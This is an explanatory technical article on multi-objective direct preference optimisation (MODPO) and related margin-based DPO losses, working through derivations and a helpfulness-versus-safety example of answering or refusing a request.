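# Multi-objective direct preference optimisation: how margin-based methods work and when they fail under conflicting objectives

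## Preference pairs, DPO and conflicting objectives

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate model to score answers and then train the language model to earn high scores. In its original form, DPO handles one objective, namely whatever the labellers had in mind when they chose. Developers usually have several. They may want a chatbot to be helpful and also to refuse help with crimes, and these goals conflict on some prompts.

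Multi-objective versions of DPO try to optimise for several objectives at once. The best known is multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*. MODPO uses the scores for a second objective to shift the gap that the loss requires between the two answers. Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024) argue in *Unified Preference Optimization* that MODPO "degenerates completely" when the second objective contradicts the label and carries enough weight. Their argument depends on one factor in the gradient of the loss, a number between 0 and 1 that is already present in plain DPO.

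### From preference pairs to rewards

A preference pair is a prompt $x$ with two responses and a label marking which one is preferred. The usual notation is $y_w$ for the preferred response (the winner) and $y_l$ for the rejected one (the loser). Developers typically sample both responses from a model that has had supervised fine-tuning, which is next-word training on good demonstrations, and then have people or another AI model choose between them. The label doesn't record how strong the preference was.

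To get from choices to scores, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every response a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the gap between two rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

With a reward gap of 0, the labellers split evenly. With a gap of 2, about 88% of them choose the better response, and with a gap of 6, about 99.75% do. With enough votes, we can therefore infer the size of the gap from the share of votes. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the gap, so only gaps appear from here on.

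RLHF fits a reward model to the labels and then looks for the language model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the supervised fine-tuned model from which training starts. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and because an unpenalised model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The standard algorithm for maximising this objective is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeatedly samples answers from the model, scores them and adjusts the model to favour the better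 ones. Song's (2026) survey, *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, still treats the objective as central and presents PPO, DPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) as different ways to maximise it. GRPO rewards answers that score above the average of a sampled group.

### The DPO loss and its gradient

The penalised problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\Big).$$

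In words: take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each by an exponential of its reward, and rescale so that they sum to 1. The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, and nobody can compute it for a language model. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the equation for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

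The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is identical in both, so it cancels. What remains is a quantity that anyone with the two models can calculate, the implicit reward gap:

$$h = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right].$$

The margin $h$ is positive when training has made the preferred response more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the reference model. The DPO loss is the average of $-\log \sigma(h)$ over the dataset. Minimising it is a binary classification problem that requires no separate reward model and no sampling of new responses during training.

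For a single pair, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma(-h)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

Gradient descent steps against this gradient. The bracket therefore fixes the direction of the step: up for the log-probability of the preferred response, down for that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-h)$ is the gradient weight, and it fixes how strongly this pair moves the model compared with the others. At the start of training the two models are identical, so $h = 0$ and every pair has weight 0.5. Once the model has opened a gap of 2 in the label's favour the weight is down to 0.12, and at a gap of 5 it is below 0.01. A pair that the model orders wrongly by 2 has weight 0.88. Training effort thus flows to the pairs that the model still gets wrong, and Rafailov and colleagues found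 that a naive version without the weight could make the language model degenerate. (A reader who checks the derivation should use the main text of their paper. The appendix prints the two log-ratios the wrong way round, which would turn the weight into $\sigma(h)$.)

The weight is never negative, so one pair on its own can only push towards its label. It never quite reaches zero either, so on a pair whose labels are one-sided, meaning that they always name the same winner, there is no finite gap at which the push stops. Contrary labels are what stop it. Suppose that many labellers judge the same two responses and a share $p$ of them choose the first. The average push on $h$ is then proportional to

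$$p\,\sigma(-h) - (1-p)\,\sigma(h) = p - \sigma(h),$$

which vanishes when $\sigma(h) = p$. With $p = 0.88$ the gap settles at 2, exactly the reward gap that produced those votes. Where each pair carries a single label, any such counterweight has to come from similar pairs elsewhere in the data, or from stopping early.

### Adding a second objective

The simplest way to handle several objectives is to add them up. Linear scalarisation gives each objective $i$ a reward $r_i$ and a weight $w_i$, with weights that sum to 1, and treats the weighted sum as a single reward. Zhou and colleagues write the goal as

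$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

which is the old problem with a new reward, so the exact solution above carries over unchanged.

Multi-objective RLHF handles conflicting objectives by training one reward model per objective, choosing a set of weights, and running PPO on the weighted sum. The reward models can be reused, but each new set of weights needs its own run of reinforcement learning. In Zhou and colleagues' safety experiments, one such run took 13.8 GPU hours, against 4.0 for MODPO. They tested six weightings, which at that rate would take about 83 GPU hours with multi-objective RLHF. They also argue that conflicting objectives aggravate RLHF's existing instability. The DPO variants aim to remove both problems, but reinforcement learning is still in use. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning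 to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, describe it as the de facto approach for complex reasoning tasks.

Adding up the objectives assumes that preferences combine linearly. Zhou and colleagues list this as a limitation, since real preferences may not combine this way. For example, someone who rejects any response that fails on safety, however helpful it is, does not have linear preferences.

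### The worked example: answer or refuse

Badrinath and colleagues illustrate the trouble with a user who wants a chatbot to list the worst profane words. The model can comply or decline, and the response marked as preferred in the dataset they drew on is a rambling complaint about human stupidity that does neither. A cleaner version of the same dilemma has a dangerous request and two responses. Response A answers it in full. Response B refuses. A leads by 2 on helpfulness and trails by 6 on safety. Both weights are 0.5, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Since only gaps matter, the lower score in each column can be set to zero:

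| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (answers in full) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B (refuses) | 0 | 6 | 3 |

The weighted gap, A minus B, is −2, so the ideal model favours B. The exact solution multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by $e^{-2/0.5} = e^{-4}$, or about 1/55. If the reference model was equally likely to produce either, the ideal model gives B about 98% of their joint probability.

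Now suppose that the training labels concern helpfulness, which makes helpfulness the label objective, with weight $w_k = 0.5$. By the Bradley-Terry formula, about 88% of the labels name A as the preferred response. Safety is an auxiliary objective, which means that it enters the loss through a reward function rather than the labels. The auxiliary margin $m$ is the weighted auxiliary reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. When A is preferred, $m = 0.5 \times (0 - 6) = -3$, and the negative margin makes this a conflicting pair. The label is also outweighed, because the safety deficit of 3 exceeds the weighted helpfulness lead of 1, so the rejected response has the higher total weighted reward.

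The label on a conflicting pair is not always outweighed. If helpfulness has weight $w$, the weighted gap is $2w - 6(1-w) = 8w - 6$, which is positive when $w$ exceeds 0.75. At a weight of 0.8, the two objectives still disagree about A and B, but the weighted sum agrees with the labelled preference. Plain DPO on the helpfulness labels would aim for $h = 2$ at every weight because it does not use the safety scores, whereas the correct target at equal weights is $h = -2$.

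### The Pareto front

The data do not determine the weights. Users have to choose them and may choose differently, so researchers often compare families of models. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model dominates it. The Pareto front is the set of all Pareto optimal models or, in some papers, the set of their scores. Moving along the front to improve one objective worsens at least one other.

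If A and B were the only possible responses, a model would be fully described by its probability of answering A, and the average scores would lie on a straight line between (2, 0) and (0, 6). The whole line is the Pareto front. Moving ten percentage points of probability from B to A gains 0.2 in helpfulness and loses 0.6 in safety. Different weights select different points on the line. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a reference model that is indifferent between the two responses, a helpfulness weight of 0.7 gives A 31% of the probability, 0.75 gives it 50%, and 0.8 gives it 69%. The KL penalty makes this change gradual. Without it, the model would always refuse at weights below 0.75 and always comply at weights above it.

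The literature seems to disagree on whether varying the weights can reach the entire front. Lu and colleagues state that fixed weights provably miss its non-convex parts. The weights fix the slope of a straight line, and maximising the weighted sum moves that line outward until it last touches the attainable scores, which never happens inside a dent in the front. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, report that weighted sums find every Pareto-optimal policy when policies may be random, and that the result fails in general only for deterministic ones. Random policies fill the dents because choosing randomly between two models can give any weighted average of their scores. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) finds the same shape in a related class of decision problems, where the front lies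 on the boundary of a convex polytope and mixtures of deterministic policies give the points between its corners.

Both positions can be right, because they concern different sets of models. The convexity result covers every possible assignment of probabilities to responses. A real network can produce only some of these, and that smaller set may well have dents. The experiments don't clearly show how large the dents are for modern language models. One of the two methods that Lu and colleagues propose multiplies the weighted reward by a bonus whenever training extends the front. On mathematics problems, with GRPO and weights that stressed accuracy, it raised average accuracy across the front from 83.2% to 85.0% and also shortened the answers. But the bonus rescales the weighted sum without changing the ratio between the weights, so this gain is weak evidence that the model reached a dent.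 Faster or steadier learning could also explain it. Their second method does change the weights during training, but again for a reason unrelated to geometry: they say some objectives are easier to learn and stop improving early, while fixed weights keep directing training effort to them.

Qiu and colleagues note that weighted sums can also be hard to control, because the solution can respond poorly to the weights. The jump at 0.75 in the unpenalised example shows one way this can happen. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) adds that simple scalarisation can favour some objectives and neglect others.

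### Three meanings of "conflict"

Papers on multi-objective alignment use the word "conflict" for at least three different things, and some arguments slide from one to another.

Objectives A and B conflict on a pair when the response preferred under A differs from the one preferred under B. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this preference conflict. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) defines a conflict rate as the share of such pairs among those labelled for both objectives. The conflict rate is a property of the dataset, so one can calculate it before training.

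**The gradients point in opposing directions.** Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, define two gradients as conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative, so a small gradient step that improves one task makes the other worse. This is a property of a model at a given point in training. Suppose each objective has its own DPO loss, with $h$ measured as A over B in both. On the A/B pair, the helpfulness gradient is $-\beta\,\sigma(-h)\,v$ and the safety gradient is $+\beta\,\sigma(h)\,v$, where $v$ is the same bracket as before. These gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

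The two losses in this case differ by $h$ and do not cancel, so Li and colleagues overstate the conflict when they write that one is the negative of the other. The weighted sum of the losses has a minimum where $\sigma(h)$ equals the weight on helpfulness. With equal weights, the minimum is at $h = 0$, which leaves the odds between A and B as they were in the reference model. Training can therefore settle, but on the wrong value for this example, where the ideal is −2. The labels show that safety favours B, but not that it does so three times as strongly as helpfulness favours A.

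Opposed gradients are common in multi-task training, and Yu and colleagues write that they are "not detrimental on their own", since averaging them is still the correct way to descend the combined loss. They attribute the damage to cases where one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply. Their remedy removes the component of each gradient that opposes the other. On an isolated conflicting pair, it would remove both gradients entirely, because they point in exactly opposite directions. A real batch averages over many pairs that share the same parameters, so the overall gradients may agree even if some pairs conflict, or conflict even if no single pair does.

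**No available model can improve both objectives.** Here the model is already on the Pareto front and a trade-off is unavoidable. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) call the local version of this a Pareto-critical point, where no small change to the parameters reduces every loss at once or, equivalently, some weighted average of the gradients is zero. Every Pareto-optimal model is Pareto critical, but a Pareto-critical model need not be optimal, since a better one may exist further away. Conflicting gradients don't make a model Pareto critical either. Two gradients at 120 degrees conflict by the cosine test, but a small step midway between their descent directions still lowers both losses. Such a step is impossible only if the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero.

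A conflicting pair does not imply this third kind of conflict, because a pair contains only two of a vast number of possible responses. Suppose an unsampled response, C, addresses what the person was trying to achieve and explains a safe way to do it. It might score 3 on helpfulness, more than A, and 7 on safety, more than B, since a bare refusal may leave the person to try the dangerous route anyway. Moving probability from A and B to C would then improve a model on both objectives. Li and colleagues build their method on generating responses of this kind, but a weaker response than they require could also produce a joint improvement. A model that splits evenly between A and B averages 1 on helpfulness and 3 on safety, so a response that scores 1.5 and 5 would raise both averages, even though A is more helpful and B is safer.

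The A/B pair carries no information about any of this. If it were the whole dataset, every model would be Pareto critical for the two DPO losses, because their gradients always cancel under some weighting. Yet the actual rewards could still rise together. The losses depend only on the odds between A and B, and C's probability changes as a side effect. Song points out more generally that sampling decides which behaviours enter alignment at all. Tsoi and Dönmez therefore treat the conflict rate and the possibility of joint improvement as separate questions, and the conflict rate predicted whether joint improvement was possible in only one of their two datasets.

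Whether a response is available also depends on how often the reference model produces it. C's weighted sum is 5 and B's is 3, so the odds of C over B are about 55 times higher in the ideal model than in the reference model. If the reference model produces C a hundredth as often as B, the ideal model produces C a little over half as often as B. If the reference model produces C a ten-thousandth as often, the ideal model still refuses about 180 times for every time it gives the better answer.

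## How MODPO adds a second objective to DPO

Neither of the simple DPO methods reaches the target of −2 on the A/B pair. Plain DPO on the helpfulness labels targets +2. The other method adds a DPO loss on safety labels. *Beyond One-Preference-for-All* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the MODPO paper, used it as a baseline. With equal weights, and with both sets of labels in the Bradley-Terry proportions, the summed loss reaches its minimum at about −0.23. It falls short because B's share of the safety votes hardly grows once the safety gap is large. A gap of 6 already gives B 99.75% of those votes, and a gap of 60 could add only another 0.25 percentage points, so a loss that averages votes barely reflects how much safer B is.

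MODPO takes preference labels from only one objective and brings in the others through reward functions, which, unlike the labels, measure how much better one response is than another. Zhou and colleagues posted the preprint in October 2023. In August 2024, they last revised it and published the method in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

### Deriving the loss

The method needs preference pairs for at least one objective, the label objective $k$. Feedback on the other objectives can take any form, including marks on single responses, as long as it yields a reward function. To keep the formulas short, write the weighted auxiliary rewards as one term:

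$$a(x,y) = \sum_{i \neq k} w_i\, r_i(x,y), \qquad m = a(x,y_w) - a(x,y_l).$$

The derivation starts from the same exact solution as DPO's, with the weighted sum of all rewards in place of the single reward. If $\pi^*$ is the ideal model for that sum, then

$$w_k\, r_k(x,y) + a(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

This equation alone is no use for training, since the data contain no labels for the weighted sum. They do contain labels for objective $k$. So the next step is to solve for that objective's reward:

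$$r_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{w_k}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) - a(x,y)\right].$$

In words: take the total reward that the ideal model implies, subtract the part that the auxiliary objectives account for, and divide by $w_k$ to undo the weighting. What is left has to explain the helpfulness labels. The Bradley-Terry model makes the probability of a label depend on the difference between $r_k$ for the two responses. $Z(x)$ cancels as it did in DPO, and the two log-ratios combine into the implicit reward gap $h$:

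$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{h - m}{w_k}\right).$$

To turn this into a loss, Zhou and colleagues replace the ideal model with the model in training and the true auxiliary rewards with fitted ones. Then they maximise the likelihood of the labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{h - m}{w_k}\right)\right].$$

The quantity inside $\sigma$ is the logit. If the label objective has all the weight, then $w_k = 1$ and $m = 0$, and the loss is plain DPO.

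For the A/B pair with A preferred, $m = 0.5 \times (0 - 6) = -3$ and the logit is $(h + 3)/0.5 = 2h + 6$. The ideal model has $h = -2$, which makes the logit 2. This matches the true helpfulness gap between A and B, and means that A should be preferred in 88% of the helpfulness labels. So a model that strongly favours refusing can still fit labels where answering is usually preferred, because the formula attributes the difference between the two to safety.

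### What the margin does

The loss for a pair is low when the logit is well above zero, that is, when $h$ is well above $m$. If the auxiliary reward is higher for the preferred response, $m$ is positive and the gap must be larger than in DPO to achieve the same loss. If the auxiliary reward is higher for the rejected response, $m$ is negative and a small or even negative gap is enough.

Response C from the earlier example, the safe explanation that scores 3 on helpfulness and 7 on safety, gives two agreeing pairs. All three pairs below use equal weights, with the preferred response listed first.

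| Pair | Helpfulness gap | Safety gap | $m$ | Logit | Ideal $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | −6 | −3 | $2h + 6$ | −2 |
| C over B | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | $2h - 1$ | 2 |
| C over A | 1 | 7 | 3.5 | $2h - 7$ | 4 |

In every row, the ideal $h$ equals $m$ plus half the helpfulness gap. In general, it equals $m$ plus $w_k$ times the gap in the label objective's reward. The auxiliary margin sets a baseline, and the labels determine how far above or below it $h$ should be.

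At the start of training, $h = 0$ for every pair, so plain DPO gives them all the same loss, 0.69. The MODPO loss is about 0.0025 for A over B, 1.3 for C over B and 7.0 for C over A. Learning the A/B label can therefore barely reduce the loss, while learning to prefer C to A can reduce it a lot. A low loss here also means a small gradient weight, which is the starting point for Badrinath and colleagues' objection.

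There is another way to read the same formula. Moving $a(x,y)$ inside the logarithm gives

$$\frac{h-m}{w_k} = \frac{\beta}{w_k}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\tilde\pi(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\tilde\pi(y_l \mid x)}\right], \qquad \tilde\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{a(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This is DPO with $\beta/w_k$ in place of $\beta$ and a different reference model, $\tilde\pi$, which is the ideal model for the weighted auxiliary rewards alone. In the A/B example, $\tilde\pi$ has odds of $e^{-6}$, about 1 to 403, for A over B. DPO on the helpfulness labels then multiplies these odds by $e^{2}$, about 7.4, giving the correct odds of about 1 to 55. Ordinary DPO starts training at its reference model, where every logit is zero. MODPO instead starts at $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, while its loss measures distance from $\tilde\pi$, so the A/B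 pair has a logit of 6 before the first step.

### From a reward function to a front

Zhou and colleagues divide the procedure into three stages. The first produces the auxiliary rewards, the second trains a language model for one choice of weights, and the optional third repeats the training for other weights.

The two MODPO experiments handle the first stage differently. The safety experiment used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers. Each prompt comes with two responses from Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, and separate labels for the more helpful response and the safer one. The helpfulness labels went into the MODPO loss, and the safety labels were used to train an auxiliary reward. The second experiment, on answering questions from Wikipedia passages, skipped the first stage and used three reward models that an earlier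 project had published, one each for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. It paired each in turn with people's overall preferences.

An auxiliary reward can also be a plain formula, such as a length penalty, which needs no trained reward model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues' reference code includes a script that balances human preference against length when the model summarises long texts.

Because of this freedom, the same weight can mean different things for different rewards. With Bradley-Terry rewards, a gap of 2 means that 88% of labellers prefer the higher-scoring answer. The borrowed relevance reward instead gives +1 for each part of a sentence without an error and −1 for each part with one, and Zhou and colleagues add these up over the whole answer. Suppose two answers have eight such parts each, with one irrelevant part in the preferred answer and three in the rejected one. They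 score 6 and 2. With a weight of 0.6 on relevance and 0.4 on the labels, $m = 2.4$ and the logit starts at −6. If the reward used ±0.1 instead of ±1, the same weights would give a starting logit of −0.6. A developer therefore can't tell from a weight of 0.6 how much relevance will influence the model, and has to check what the trained models do.

Zhou and colleagues used helpfulness weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 in their safety experiments, and weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1 in their question-answering experiments. They scored each model every tenth of a pass through the data until training converged, then plotted the average reward on one objective against the other, keeping only the points on the Pareto front. When comparing MODPO with RLHF, they also plotted each reward against the KL divergence from the reference model, because a slightly higher reward at a much higher divergence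 can be a sign that a model is exploiting errors in the reward function.

Each weight vector needs its own trained model, but every run can reuse the auxiliary rewards. Varying the weights in steps of 0.2 gives six combinations for two objectives, 21 for three and 56 for four. Zhou and colleagues combined only two objectives at a time. A developer who knows the desired balance in advance doesn't need to train a model for every combination and can tune the weights like any other setting.

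### Two lines of code and an implicit reward

The change to a DPO program is small. RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* fits the plain DPO loss into a few lines, which compute $h$ and pass it to the loss. Zhou and colleagues count two extra lines for MODPO. In the notation used here, they amount to this:

```
m = (aux[preferred] - aux[rejected]) @ w_aux
logit = (h - m) / w_k
```

The first line subtracts the auxiliary rewards of the rejected response from those of the preferred one and takes the weighted sum, which covers any number of auxiliary objectives. The second puts the result into the logit. (Anyone copying the pseudocode from the preprint should note that it spells the name of the auxiliary rewards in two different ways, so it will not run as printed.)

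The auxiliary rewards don't change during training, so $m$ is fixed for each pair and a developer can compute all the margins beforehand. Zhou and colleagues argue that the margin therefore adds no noise and should not make training less stable than DPO. The margin can still add a constant error if the reward function is wrong.

For the safety reward itself they used a shortcut. Instead of training a separate scoring model, they ran ordinary DPO on the safety labels. By DPO's own derivation, the resulting model $\pi_\phi$ contains a reward:

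$$r_{\mathrm{safe}}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

A response scores well on safety if safety training made it more likely. The formula omits the $\beta \log Z(x)$ term, which would cancel in $m$. Zhou and colleagues compared this implicit reward with a conventional one, in which a linear layer computes a score from the language model's internal representation of the text. In their synthetic safety task, neither reward gave a strictly better front.

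The size of an implicit reward depends on the labels used to train it. If the labels always favour the same response in a pair, training keeps widening the reward gap without limit. The size of the safety margin then depends partly on when the developer stopped the first stage, so the effect of a given safety weight in the second stage is also partly arbitrary. A conventional reward model fitted to the same labels would have the same problem.

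If both objectives have preference pairs, either can supply the labels. Suppose safety supplies them in the A/B example and helpfulness becomes the auxiliary objective. About 99.75% of the labels now prefer B, and for a pair with that label $m = 0.5 \times (0 - 2) = -1$. If $h'$ is the gap of B over A, the logit is $2h' + 2$, which equals the true safety gap of 6 at the ideal value $h' = 2$. The target model is the same as before and the objectives still conflict on this pair, but the label now agrees with the weighted sum, whereas the helpfulness label disagreed with it. In theory the choice of labels is arbitrary. Zhou and colleagues tried both and again found that neither front strictly dominated the other.

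### Why the label objective needs some weight

MODPO cannot train a model that ignores the label objective, here helpfulness, because $w_k = 0$ would mean dividing by zero. The derivation recovers the helpfulness reward by subtracting the safety part from the total and dividing by $w_k$. If helpfulness has no weight, the total contains no helpfulness reward to recover, so the helpfulness labels carry no information about the ideal model.

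The target itself behaves well as the weight shrinks. In the A/B example the ideal $h$ is $8w_k - 6$, which goes smoothly to −6 as $w_k$ goes to zero. The loss does not behave well:

| $w_k$ | Logit for A over B | Logit at the start | Ideal $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2h + 6$ | 6 | −2 |
| 0.1 | $10h + 54$ | 54 | −5.2 |
| 0.01 | $100h + 594$ | 594 | −5.92 |

At a weight of 0.01, moving $h$ by 0.1 changes the logit by 10, enough to take the predicted share of labels for A from under 1% to over 99%. The labels therefore give information about helpfulness only when $h$ is close to the margin. Zhou and colleagues never used a positive weight below 0.1, so their experiments don't show how the method behaves at such small weights.

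In the safety experiments, the endpoint with a helpfulness weight of zero is the DPO model trained on safety alone. This model already supplies the implicit safety reward, so the first stage produces both the auxiliary reward and one end of the front. The MODPO paper also proposes handling the endpoint by randomising the labels and setting $w_k$ to 1, but does not test this.

### What Proposition 1 proves

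Zhou and colleagues state that minimising the MODPO loss gives "the *exact* optimal policy" for the weighted objective, but the result they cite in support, Proposition 1 in the appendix, is narrower than this claim.

It concerns which reward functions the formula can express. Two reward functions count as equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, since such rewards predict the same labels and have the same ideal model. The proposition takes a reference model that gives every response some probability, any positive $\beta$ and any function $f(x,y)$ whatsoever. Every reward function is then equivalent to one of the form

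$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - f(x,y)$$

for some model $\pi$.

The proof takes a few lines. Start with any reward $r$ and define $g = r + f$. The KL-penalised problem has an exact solution for every reward, so $g$ has an ideal model $\pi_g$, and

$$r(x,y) + f(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_g(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Subtracting $f$ and the $Z$ term from both sides gives the right side the required form. The left side becomes $r$ minus a term that depends only on the prompt, which is equivalent to $r$. Replacing $\beta$ with $\beta/w_k$ and $f$ with $a/w_k$ gives MODPO's formula, though the appendix omits the factor $\beta$ when it prints this formula. With $f = 0$, the proposition reduces to a theorem that Rafailov and colleagues proved for DPO.

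So the margin does not restrict what the helpfulness reward can be. If labellers prefer A to B by some gap $d$, there is a model that expresses this preference, with $h = m + w_k d$. This holds whether $m$ is −3 or +3, because $f$ was arbitrary, so conflicting pairs do not force the formula into a contradiction. But the proposition establishes only that a suitable model exists. It does not involve a dataset, a loss or a training procedure, so it does not show that training on a given set of labels will find that model.

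### What equivalence to RLHF assumes

The claim that MODPO solves the multi-objective RLHF problem requires several assumptions beyond the existence of a suitable model. DPO also needs most of these assumptions.

The labels must follow the Bradley-Terry model. The derivation equates $\sigma((h-m)/w_k)$ with the share of labellers who prefer one response, so the data must contain both verdicts in the right proportions, either for the same pair or across enough similar pairs. Zhou and colleagues departed from this in their synthetic experiments. They relabelled the pairs with two large reward models and always chose the higher-scoring response as the winner, so each pair could receive only one verdict from a given reward model.

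The comparisons must also connect the responses. If the data compare only A with B, even a perfect fit determines only the odds between those two and leaves C's probability open. Rafailov and colleagues note that Bradley-Terry estimates usually need additional constraints to have any guarantee, because the model determines rewards only up to a constant per prompt. DPO removes that ambiguity by requiring the probabilities to sum to 1, but this doesn't determine the odds between responses that no comparisons connect. No dataset covers more than a small fraction of the possible responses to a prompt, so in practice the result depends on how the network generalises from the pairs it was trained on.

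Unlike plain DPO, MODPO assumes that the auxiliary rewards are correct in size as well as in sign. The helpfulness labels can't correct an error in the safety score. Suppose the reward function puts the safety gap between A and B at 8 instead of 6. Then $m = -4$, and the labels are fitted exactly at $h = -3$. The odds of A over B fall to 1 in 403, when they should be 1 in 55. RLHF with the same reward function would make the same mistake on this pair, so the equivalence can hold even where both methods miss what users want. However, PPO scores whatever the model generates during training, including a response like C if one turns up, while MODPO uses only the scores of the stored pairs. The reward function's scores for other responses, whether right or wrong, therefore affect PPO but not MODPO.

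Finally, the proposition allows the model $\pi$ to assign any probabilities to responses, and it describes only the global minimum of the loss. A real network can represent only some assignments, and training stops short of the minimum. Zhou and colleagues trained with LoRA, which narrows the range further because it freezes the original network and learns small low-rank adjustments to its weights. PPO faces the same restrictions, but two methods with the same ideal solution can stop at different places. MODPO's path towards that solution depends on the gradient, which the proposition does not cover.

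## Other DPO losses that use a margin

MODPO is one of several methods that subtract a number from the implicit reward gap before computing the DPO loss. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, write the common form as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(r_w - r_l - \gamma)\big],$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards that the model in training implies for the preferred and the rejected response, and $\gamma$ is the margin. With DPO's implicit rewards, $r_w - r_l$ is $h$. The formulas look alike, but the margin stands for different things in different methods. In some it measures how strong or how trustworthy the label is. In others it comes from a second objective, which may favour the rejected response.

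### Target margins for a single objective

The simplest margin is a positive constant. SimPO, a DPO variant from 2024, uses

$$\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma_0,$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the response. The reward is an average log-probability per token, so SimPO needs no reference model. The target margin $\gamma_0$ is the same for every pair.

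Sun and colleagues replace the constant with a separate margin for each pair, which they recalculate during training from the model's current reward gap. Pairs that the model already clearly separates get a larger margin, and near ties get a smaller one because their labels are less reliable. They report an average gain of 4.4% over other methods on standard chatbot benchmarks. Their formula treats the margins as shares of a total, which makes sense only if none is negative.

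A positive target margin raises a pair's gradient weight. At $h = 0$, for example, a margin of 1 raises it from 0.5 to 0.73. These methods therefore push the model harder towards the labelled preference than plain DPO does. Their losses do not include a second objective.

### ODPO: a margin for the strength of a preference

DPO with an offset (ODPO) uses the margin to record how much better the preferred response is. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, define the loss as

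$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(h - \Delta)\big], \qquad \Delta = \alpha\, f\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big).$$

Here $s$ is a quality score, $f$ is an increasing function and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the offset. With $\alpha = 0$ the loss is plain DPO. To justify the formula, Amini and colleagues add Gumbel noise to each implied reward. The preferred response then has the higher noisy reward with probability $\sigma(h)$, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and its noisy reward is higher by more than $\Delta$ with probability $\sigma(h - \Delta)$.

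In their experiments, the same score determines both the label and the offset. The response with the higher score is labelled as preferred, so the score gap is always positive. They chose the logarithm for $f$, so the offset is still negative when the gap is below 1. With $\alpha = 1$ and a score gap of $g$, the gradient weight at the start of training is $g/(1+g)$. A gap of 2 gives 0.67, a gap of 1 gives DPO's usual 0.5, and a gap of 0.01 gives about 0.01.

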